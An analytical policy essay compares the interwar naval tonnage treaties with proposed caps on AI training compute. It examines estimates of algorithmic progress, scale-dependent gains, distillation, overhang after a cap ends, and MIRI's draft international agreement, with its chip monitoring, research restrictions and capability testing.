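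The claim that effort moves into other routes or that they improve anyway combines two possibilities. In the clearest naval case of effort moving, Japan replaced a planned 1,000-ton destroyer with a torpedo boat small enough to be exempt. The evidence that effort moved in this way for cruisers is much weaker. There is better evidence that improvement would have come anyway, since engineers already knew several of the techniques that later made ships lighter. Either possibility would erode a compute cap, but the difference matters when judging whether the cap itself speeds up the other routes.

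A cap could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test ideas. Barnett's 2025 paper examines 36 improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, that were used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the compute used in the original publication's experiments. A cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed about half of the improvements. A cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips would also have allowed about half.

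Some of these experiments were tiny by today's standards. Those in the paper that introduced the transformer, the basic design of modern language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/250,000 of the EU threshold. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no operations, though some of those nine needed many chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, would have been allowed under any FLOP cap, but its developers used hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s.

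These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the improvements took more compute than estimated. Half of the improvements may also have produced much more or much less than half of the progress. But researchers with little compute would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. Barnett thinks tight caps could steer them towards methods that need less compute, much as the naval limits led British engineers to make saving weight their first priority in machinery. He also found that, excluding methods that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop new methods was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median method would take 10^24 FLOP to develop by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research.

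The naval record does not support the last claim, that the gains make up for what the cap rules out. Better design freed only an estimated 9 to 17 per cent of a treaty cruiser's weight over about fifteen years. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The case that better methods can make up for missing compute has to rest on those estimates, because the gains in cruiser design were far smaller.

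### Two comparisons in one

The phrase "from cruisers to algorithms" pairs the naval example from one comparison with the AI example from another. The treaty's total tonnage limits did not count cruisers, so building them could be diversion. A better algorithm is an efficiency gain, because it lets a developer get more from compute that the cap does count.

| | Diversion | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
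| Naval example | Building cruisers with money meant for battleships | Fitting more armour into a ship of the same tonnage |
| Counterpart under a training cap | Spending more compute on running a model | Algorithmic progress |
| What the cap misses | The extra compute | How well developers use the permitted compute |
| Direct response | Count the new category too | Lower the cap as methods improve |

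*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress in two ways: how much less compute a fixed capability needs, and how much capability rises for a fixed amount of compute. The British battleship Queen Elizabeth is a naval example of the first, because its new engines gave the same power for about half the weight. The change from Suffren to Algérie is an example of the second.

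Under a cap, the rise in capability at fixed compute determines how good the best lawful model can be. The fall in compute at fixed capability determines who can train a previously forbidden model and when developers can do so lawfully. Barnett warns that dangerous models might eventually need so little compute that someone could train them on a small, unmonitored cluster, or even a single consumer chip. Lowering the legal threshold alone would not solve that problem, because inspectors would have to find far more machines.

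Inference is a better counterpart to the cruiser. It is a separate use of compute, it can substitute for part of a larger training run, and governments could later limit it separately. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of inference might require large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But more inference after a cap would not by itself be evidence of diversion, because companies already run their models on a huge scale without any cap, just as navies already needed new cruisers at the time of the Washington treaty.

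The two comparisons would overlap if a cap led a company to spend less on chips and more on researchers. The shift in spending would be diversion, and any better methods the researchers found would be an efficiency gain. With AI systems that can do research themselves, the company could also use inference that the cap doesn't count to find methods that make each permitted training run more effective, whereas cruisers could not be used to design better battleships.

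### Where ships and methods differ

A cruiser added to a fleet's strength but could not take a battleship's place against other battleships. Better methods act on the capped input itself. The usual measure is:

*Effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods, relative to a base year*

Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a developer whose methods are ten times as efficient as those of the base year can train a model equivalent to one that would have taken 10^26 FLOP that year. This assumes that the efficiency gain is as large at the permitted scale. Ship designers had no similar multiplier, since even weightless engines would have freed less than a fifth of a treaty cruiser's weight.

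How much shared improvements weaken a cap also depends on its purpose. The Washington treaty fixed a ratio between fleets, so if every navy had made its ships a tenth better, the balance would have stayed the same. Shared improvements would likewise matter much less to a compute cap meant only to preserve a balance between two countries. They would weaken a cap meant to keep AI below a dangerous level, because equal gains bring every developer closer to that level.

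Methods also spread faster than ship designs. A navy that learned how France had armoured Algérie still had to spend years building a ship, whereas AI developers can use a published method in their next training run. Of the 17 improvements that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five. A cap that stopped research in one country would therefore do little if researchers elsewhere continued to publish.

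Finished models can spread too. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, report that open equivalents of the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Barnett puts the files of the leading open models at about one terabyte and doubts that a state could prove it had deleted every copy of a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the Washington treaty's list of named ships to scrap. Other governments could see that a battleship had been scrapped, and its owner could not restore it from a hidden copy.

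### What happens when a cap ends

A temporary cap might leave developers with unused chips and methods that they could apply all at once when it ended. People in AI policy call this an overhang. They worry less about when dangerous AI arrives than about how quickly developers would reach it after the cap, with little time to test each new model.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that temporarily stops improving its AI while its compute continues to grow. It resumes with more compute, so it can recover part of the lost time. The table applies the model's formula to a twelve-month pause starting at month 12, assuming for illustration that compute doubles every year.

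| Date of a milestone without the pause | Date with the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Just after month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months |
| Month 36 | Month 40 | 4 months |
| Month 48 | Month 50 | 2 months |

The laboratory never overtakes the schedule it would have followed without a pause, but it passes the later milestones faster.

Whether this makes the pause dangerous depends on how speed affects risk. In the model, the laboratory runs some risk for as long as it holds its current system, so waiting adds risk. But moving faster through later levels reduces risk by shortening the time spent at each one. The two effects balance if the pause begins at month 12.8, and a later pause raises the total risk.

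This result assumes that the risk of advancing is proportional to speed, so that going twice as fast carries twice the monthly risk for half as long. If risk rises more steeply, catching up quickly could make things worse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* attributes this point to Trammell and Aschenbrenner. It also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended, and Bostrom's inclusion of a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

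Effective compute could keep rising under a cap that allowed research to continue, unlike under a complete pause. Suppose that developers make their methods ten times as efficient under a cap of 10^25 FLOP and have enough chips for a 10^27 FLOP run when it ends. Effective compute would rise to 10^26 FLOP under the cap, then to 10^28 with the first large run afterward. The better methods raise the level before and after the cap ends, but the hundredfold jump comes from the chips. Methods that work only in very large runs would make the jump bigger.

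The naval treaties produced some overhang, such as the cruisers and tenders that Japan designed for later conversion. Navies could also use the lighter machinery of the 1930s in new battleships. But Britain had less capacity to build them, because its shipyards and arms industry had shrunk. The burst of warship building after 1936 is weak evidence of the treaties' effect, since governments were preparing for war.

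A compute cap would shrink the chip industry in the same way only if it reduced demand for chips. If companies could still buy as many as they liked for inference, factories would stay busy, and developers could switch the chips to training when the cap ended.

### Who uses the naval precedent today

A week before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China*, which uses the Washington treaty to warn about countries leaving treaties. It argues that Japan left in 1934 and built without limits, while its former partners had spent years planning their navies around the rules. It therefore favours talks with China but opposes enforceable limits on AI.

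This account overstates how one-sided Japan's exit was. The totals expired for every country at the end of 1936, and Britain, France and the United States signed a treaty that year with an escalator clause that would raise its limits if Japan stayed out. The United States had also spent years below its cruiser allowance, so the treaty had allowed some of the ships it lacked. Japan's false declaration of the Mogamis' weight while the treaties still applied better supports the institute's distrust.

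The R Street Institute also claims that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", because counting a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) does not reveal its capability. Compute is a better candidate. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, notes that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require owners to produce records of how the centres were used. Tonnage was not an exact measure of fighting strength either, as negotiators at Geneva discovered in 1927. The harder problem for AI is that the capability a developer can get from a given amount of compute changes much faster than the strength a navy could get from a ton.

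Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, view the naval treaties more favourably, counting fourteen years of limits as a real, if temporary, achievement. The Washington treaty had no verification clause, and they suggest this may be because governments thought they could watch each other build capital ships. AI software is hard to inspect because a government could change it after the inspectors left, and they list limits on computing hardware as one possible answer.

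The naval record supports only part of their explanation. Foreign governments could count warships under construction but did not reliably learn how much the ships weighed. Similarly, an observer can't tell what a data centre's owner is training just by seeing the building. Lamberth and Scharre also observe that the arms treaties of that period restricted weapons without trying to stop the spread of the science behind them. A cap on compute alone would likewise leave AI research free to spread. They warn that more efficient methods could undermine control of compute, but do not use the cruisers to make that point.

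Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject what they call "count-and-cap" logic for AI. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, that inspectors could not verify limits on it, and that China would cheat. Their historical examples are German violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements, so they do not rely on the naval precedent. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing the count-and-cap argument.

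Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny advanced chips to China through strict export controls. This is in tension with their claim that computing power is not open to inspections or ceilings, because export controls require officials to know where chips go. They could answer that the United States can impose such controls without China's consent, while a shared ceiling needs inspections inside China. Verification would then be the main obstacle, and it would remain even if algorithmic progress stopped.

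Ferguson uses Cold War history to argue the opposite, and calls for an AI arms-control agreement between the United States and China. He agrees with Dodge and Hochberg that China is behind and therefore has a reason to want limits. He thinks this makes a deal possible now, because China fears American action while China is weaker. Dodge and Hochberg think China would use a deal to slow its rivals while it caught up.

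## How fast algorithmic progress could offset a compute cap

The faster methods improve, the less time a cap on training compute could delay a capability. The delay could last years if methods improve about threefold a year, the low end of the estimates, but would last only a few months at the high end, about sixtyfold a year.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

Suppose that no training run may use more than C operations, and that better methods make each operation g times as productive every year. After t years, the largest lawful run is worth:

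*Effective compute = C × gᵗ*

A model that would need X times the cap with today's methods becomes lawful to train once gᵗ reaches X. Taking natural logarithms gives the wait:

*Years = ln X ÷ ln g*

The table applies this to a model that needs 100 times the cap and shows how long developers would take with no cap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth in the compute used to train the largest models at about fivefold a year, so without a cap effective compute would grow by a factor of 5 × g each year.

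| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years under the cap | Years without a cap | Delay from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

For a model that needs only ten times the cap, the time in each row is halved. The figures assume that the largest runs start at the cap, that regulators never lower it, and, most doubtfully, that the cap does not change g.

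### Where the rates come from

The figure of 3 is rounded from a result in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The paper fits a formula that predicts a model's error from its parameter count and amount of training data, and lets both count for more each year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which restates the result, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, so it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year.

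The formula wrongly treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Compute budgets also grew steadily over the same years, so the effects of better methods and bigger training runs are hard to separate. One of the paper's authors discusses the problem in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. He cites an argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and calls that argument potentially devastating.

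The estimate of 6 uses newer models and a broader measure of capability. It comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper funded by Google DeepMind and written by researchers there and at Epoch AI. The paper puts the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale and uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute alone raises a model's position. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data to train models of several sizes.

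On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of compute. The best models improved by another 0.297 units a year that compute did not explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, the natural logarithm of about 6, so a year of this progress raised capability about as much as a sixfold increase in compute. The factor depends heavily on the model family, since Llama 2 alone gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The estimate of 6 is also fragile because the 0.168 comes from only twelve models.

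The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies, for each score on an index of ten benchmarks, the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. It then fits a line through those records to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score fell. The weighted average of these estimates is a 57-fold fall per year, and the median is 16-fold.

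Individual slopes range from 2 to almost 30,000. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band with much less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another compute-heavy model, the average falls to 44 but the median stays at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

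Other methods give lower rates. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Methods shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times as productive over that period, or a little over 3 times a year. A separate estimate, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed test score, is also about 3 times a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, but it measures the cost of using models rather than training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares that result with a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about 4 times a year.

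| Source | What the figure covers | Factor a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods common to all developers, 2022 to 2025 | 3.4 | None given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The most capable models, leaving out copies of larger ones | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Overall judgement for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
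| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60, with an overall guess of 20 | 2 to 200 |

Some of the spread comes from what each figure includes. The 2024 paper covers only pretraining, so it misses the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. The figures also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute. A hard target can make better methods seem responsible for nearly all the progress.

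The largest difference is between catching up to a capability and reaching it first. MIRI measures how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after one developer has reached it. By then, other developers know it is possible and can often train on the first model's output.

The value of g therefore depends on where governments set the cap. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so a cap of 10^25 would forbid runs as large as those that produced some existing models. Developers could learn from those models while improving their methods, so g could plausibly be 16 or more. A cap at the level of today's largest runs would leave developers no bigger model to learn from, so values of 3 to 10 are a better guide to how soon they could surpass today's models.

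### Gains that depend on scale

Researchers measured all these rates while training runs were growing several times larger each year. If some methods work better in larger runs, part of the measured progress would stop when the runs stopped growing.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing modern components from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most components individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, the design the transformer replaced, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Including published estimates for the changes they did not test, the total gain for small models was still below a factor of 100, whereas the 2024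 estimate implies about 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a moderate error, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. If that trend holds up to the scale of a typical large training run in 2023, switching to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data cuts it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total 3,360-fold gain in efficiency.

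That total is 2.1 times a year, and the small-model total is no more than about 1.5. A model that now needs 100 times the cap could be trained within it after about 6 years at the first rate, or at least 11 at the second. The lower rate would not apply directly to a cap of 10^25 FLOP, because developers at that level already have most of the transformer's advantage. They would, however, lose the extra advantage that comes from making each run larger than the last.

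Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. As training runs grow, these models appear to gain about 63 per cent a year in efficiency over an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The 63 per cent gain comes from larger runs rather than a new invention, so it would end under a cap.

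*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability eventually stops rising after compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. It also gives a good reason to doubt this. Developers may have favoured methods that suit large runs because they expected to keep scaling, and under a cap they would look for methods that suit the permitted size.

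The experiments were small, using at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the extrapolation covers several further powers of ten. They also did not test better training data, which Epoch AI suspects is behind much of the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains need larger runs.

Mertens and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the best models. Training compute at the frontier rose about 5,000-fold in their data, and they attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to it. But the latest top model in their data is GPT-4.5, which does not use long reasoning, so the result may not hold for later models. Scale-dependence probably justifies lowering g under a cap, but not setting it near 1.

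### Would a cap slow the research?

Barnett's 2025 study of 36 pretraining innovations is the most direct attempt to measure how tight a cap would have to be to slow research. He traced the innovations through Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and counted only methods the developers had used.

The total for each innovation covers every training run in the original paper, including tests of variants. Some authors supplied figures privately. The nine innovations that took almost no operations mostly do the same mathematics more efficiently, so they can be checked without a full training run.

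The table counts the entries in his appendix that fall under a series of caps.

| Cap on operations per innovation (FLOP) | Innovations allowed, of 36 | From 2024 only, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 (39%) | 0 |
| 10^21 | 18 (50%) | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 (67%) | 1 |
| 10^23 | 29 (81%) | 3 |
| 10^24 | 36 (100%) | 8 |

The strictest training limits in current proposals start at 10^24 FLOP, which would have allowed every innovation on the list. A per-run limit would have been even looser, because most of the compute totals listed combine many runs.

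Barnett's headline figure of one half seems to understate how effective much tighter caps would be against recent work. All eight innovations from 2024 took at least 10^21 FLOP. The hardware used to develop new methods also became about 2.1 times as powerful each year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year. Researchers were therefore spending more, though not necessarily because they had to.

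Barnett's other main result is that a limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, but this rests on hardware figures for only 23 of them. Nine of the eleven innovations that took the most operations have no hardware figure. At 40 per cent of their top speed, eight H100s would need between eight months and four years to repeat the experiments for each of those nine. If all nine are counted as blocked, and the four others without a figure, which took fewer operations, are counted as allowed, the limit would still have allowed 18 of the 36.

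Barnett's study gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the gain up to 2023, and its original experiments would have fitted under a cap of 10^20 FLOP. The experiments that found a better balance of model size and data used just over 10^23. A tight cap might therefore, in principle, have allowed more than half of the progress. Barnett's study also leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, everything after pretraining, and the earlier research each paper built on.

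Several people close to the research think the need for experiments limits progress more than his totals imply. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to an Epoch AI essay. The essay adds that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues make the reverse point, that a method which pays off only in large runs may look unimpressive in a small test. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the innovations would not have happened if computing had never become cheaper, because they took trial and error that published papers leave out.

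These are good arguments against trusting a count of published experiments, but they apply mainly to very low caps or to limits on a laboratory's total compute. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP on each run, researchers could still test a method at every size they were allowed to use. They would miss methods that work only above the cap, but they could not lawfully use those methods. They might also run more experiments on chips freed from larger runs, which could raise g.

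If a cap halved the pace of research, so that a year's progress took two years, every wait under the cap would double. At g = 3, the wait for a model needing 100 times the cap would grow from 4.2 years to 8.4 years.

### DeepSeek under export controls

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the rules as based on each chip's performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. The chip shortage may have pushed its researchers towards efficiency.

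The five innovations in Barnett's list that came from DeepSeek all date from 2024, after both rounds of export controls. They include a mixture-of-experts design and a version of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates words to one another. Barnett concludes that the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably have enough hardware to run the necessary experiments.

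But the experiments behind the five innovations used a lot of compute, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in total, and four of the five are among the eleven most compute-intensive innovations on the list. Barnett also warns that five may be an overcount, because developers tend to cite their own work.

A comparison between companies also counts against the idea that scarcity made DeepSeek unusually efficient. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft, which did not have DeepSeek's trouble buying chips, got 60.5 times as much. The comparison is rough because it averages over all of a company's models, and there is weak evidence that makers of smaller models score higher. Still, if a chip shortage were the main cause of efficiency, DeepSeek should rank near the top.

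Epoch AI offers a simpler explanation for how DeepSeek caught up. If the compute needed for a capability falls severalfold each year, a follower can match a leader within months using less compute, especially if it trains on the output of the leader's model. DeepSeek also had ordinary commercial reasons to cut costs. Export controls are a poor stand-in for a cap, since they made chips harder to get but did not limit the size of a training run. DeepSeek's progress is decent evidence that efficiency gains continue when chips are restricted, but only weak evidence that the restrictions speed them up.

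### Compute outside the training run

Developers can also improve a model with compute that a training cap may not count. They can run the finished model for longer, train it on the output of a larger one, or do more work on it after pretraining.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which run for longer before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models are much more expensive to run. A one-off gain of that size would halve the time algorithmic progress needs to bring a model that requires 100 times the capped compute within the cap. Today's best models already reason, so developers could not get the same gain again.

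Some of the measured progress in training comes from moving compute from training to use. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The later one used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. MIRI's author thinks the higher running cost matters little for the most serious risks, and cites an experiment in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. That is a fair point about someone who needs only one dangerous answer, but it is less convincing for a company that serves millions of users.

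Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the capability of the model it copied and used 3 per cent of the compute. A rule that counts only the smaller model's training run misses the larger model's compute. Ansari notes that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check for distillation. But distillation cannot take the field past its best existing model. Epoch AI explains that if nobody has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reach that level of capability with less compute, but not a higher level.

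Work after pretraining is the hardest of the three to measure, because companies publish little about it. MIRI's author believes that it takes less than 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining for most models in his data, with Grok 4 as an exception. The gains can be out of proportion to the compute used. Epoch AI lists an estimate that individual methods of this kind usually improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A cap that counted only pretraining would miss both the compute used in this later work and the gains from it.

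GPT-5 probably drew on several of these inputs. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5. The company has not published either model's training compute, but outside estimates suggest that GPT-5 used less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much as Grok 4, which performed similarly and came out a month earlier.

On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 in its high-effort setting. If scores rise with compute at the average rate for the Llama families, closing that gap with no other improvements would take about 28 times as much compute. If reasoning accounts for a factor of ten, better data and other methods account for the remaining factor of about three.

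A cap set between the training compute of the two models would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have built GPT-5 under such a cap. A commenter on MIRI's post mentions a prediction by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that GPT-5 would build on GPT-4.5, and infers that GPT-5 needed the roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP already spent on GPT-4.5. Kokotajlo made the prediction before GPT-5's release, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI made the model. The cap would have stopped both models if he was right, but otherwise OpenAI could have overtaken GPT-4.5 within six months without breaking the cap.

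## Ways to keep a compute cap from being bypassed

Governments could keep better methods from undermining a compute cap by restricting research into those methods, lowering the cap as the methods improve, or basing some rules on what a model can do. They could also accept that the cap will lose its effect and use it to gain time. The most detailed proposal, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* of November 2025, draws on all four ideas.

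### Restricting research as well as compute

MIRI's draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body under a director-general would run the controls. Article IV sets the rules for training.

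| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer's government reports the code and data beforehand, American and Chinese inspectors on site approve the run in writing, and developers use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars |
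| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The last rule exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the files for many of them. The Washington treaty's limits on rebuilding old battleships served the same purpose.

Article V of the draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Chips in different buildings would count as one group if their owner networked them to work together, so a developer could not lawfully split a large run among small sites. Articles VI and VII provide for tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring how their owners use them.

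Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. MIRI worries about sudden jumps in methods as well as steady progress, and cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find a different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips. MIRI therefore defines AI broadly, because a ban that covered only machine learning might encourage researchers to look for something outside the definition, a form of diversion like Japan's switch from a small destroyer to an exempt torpedo boat.

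Hughes's plan of 1921 would also have limited the alternatives to battleships from the start. After the powers capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines in 1930, much less building fell outside the limits, though the Depression was part of the reason. This supports closing known gaps in a compute cap early. It is little evidence for or against restricting research, because no naval treaty tried to stop engineers from designing lighter engines.

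One objection to such restrictions is that they interfere with scientific freedom. MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that the ban would be narrow, that work on specialised AI could continue, and that governments already restrict some nuclear and chemical weapons research. It adds that if methods kept improving, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which would be more intrusive than the ban. The comparison with weapons research is imperfect because a more efficient way to train a dangerous model is usually also a more efficient way to train a harmless one. Even a narrow ban would therefore make harmless models harder to develop.

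Forbidden research would also be hard to detect. MIRI thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett adds that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But he warns that researchers could move to uncooperative countries, and that governments may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors.

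Monitoring chips would not solve this problem. Two-thirds of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study took no more than 10^22 FLOP each, so researchers could have developed them without any run that needed approval under the draft. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in larger runs, but a government hiding a discovery would not use it in those runs. The ban would probably work best against open publication. Restricting publication could still slow progress considerably, since developers such as DeepSeek take many of their methods from other people's published work.

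### Lowering the threshold

If methods improve anyway, governments can lower the cap. Article III of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let the director-general change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Each council member has a veto, so either the United States or China could block a permanent reduction.

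The evidence would come mainly from runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could examine the finished models, and it would have grounds to lower the cap if models trained with the same compute became more capable each year. But these runs would be limited to approved methods, so the body would probably learn little from them about progress made in secret.

The naval powers could change their limits only by negotiating a new treaty. Three of them lowered the size limit for cruisers in 1936, but Japan, whose navy worried them most, had already left the talks, so the new limit did not bind it.

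A lower compute cap is easier to break in secret, because inspectors can enforce it only on chips they know about. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. That makes a cap of 10^24 FLOP impractical to break on a small, undeclared cluster, but if governments lowered the cap to 10^23, the same cluster could reach it in about ten weeks.

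To keep the wait at two years, governments would have to reduce the size of the largest undeclared cluster as fast as they lowered the cap. The table shows how soon these limits could go no lower, across the range of researchers' estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. It assumes that both limits fall at that rate and that chips do not get faster.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until the cap falls from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | Years until the largest undeclared cluster is a single H100 |
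|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Even at the slowest rate, anyone with more than one of these chips would have to declare them within three years. MIRI expects that governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. It is unsure about data centres with 1,000 and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100. Its own limit of 16 chips would therefore already be hard to enforce.

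Barnett suggests ways to make small clusters less useful, mainly to developers who split one training run among many of them. Governments could limit the memory in an undeclared cluster, or ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic between sites, though a skilled developer might hide that traffic. Neither measure would help once a single small cluster could train a dangerous model. Lowering the cap can therefore only delay its failure unless governments also slow the research.

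### Testing what models can do

Governments could also base developers' duties on the results of capability tests. If tests showed that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks or do much of the work of AI research, for example, its developer might have to notify the government, protect the model's files or stop training. These duties would apply however little compute the developer had used.

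Barnett wants governments to require developers to report capabilities and incidents. He also suggests outside audits, interviews with staff, and inspectors based permanently at AI companies, following the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He thinks governments need a warning before AI can automate AI research. A model that could do this could find better methods without any large training run, and limits on human researchers would then achieve much less.

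Regulators can still use compute to help decide which models to test, as they do under the European Union's AI Act. MIRI's draft combines the two approaches by letting the technical body examine a model during a monitored run and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

The closest naval counterpart to testing AI models was Hoover's yardstick for comparing different types of cruisers. AI testers are better placed than the naval experts were, because they can try a model on real tasks, while the navies could not test the value of a 6-inch gun in a real battle.

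Tests of a finished model come too late to prevent its creation, and training leaves copies on many chips, which makes deletion hard to prove. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train might run on just a few. Barnett adds that current tests often miss important abilities and that their scores are hard to translate into levels of risk.

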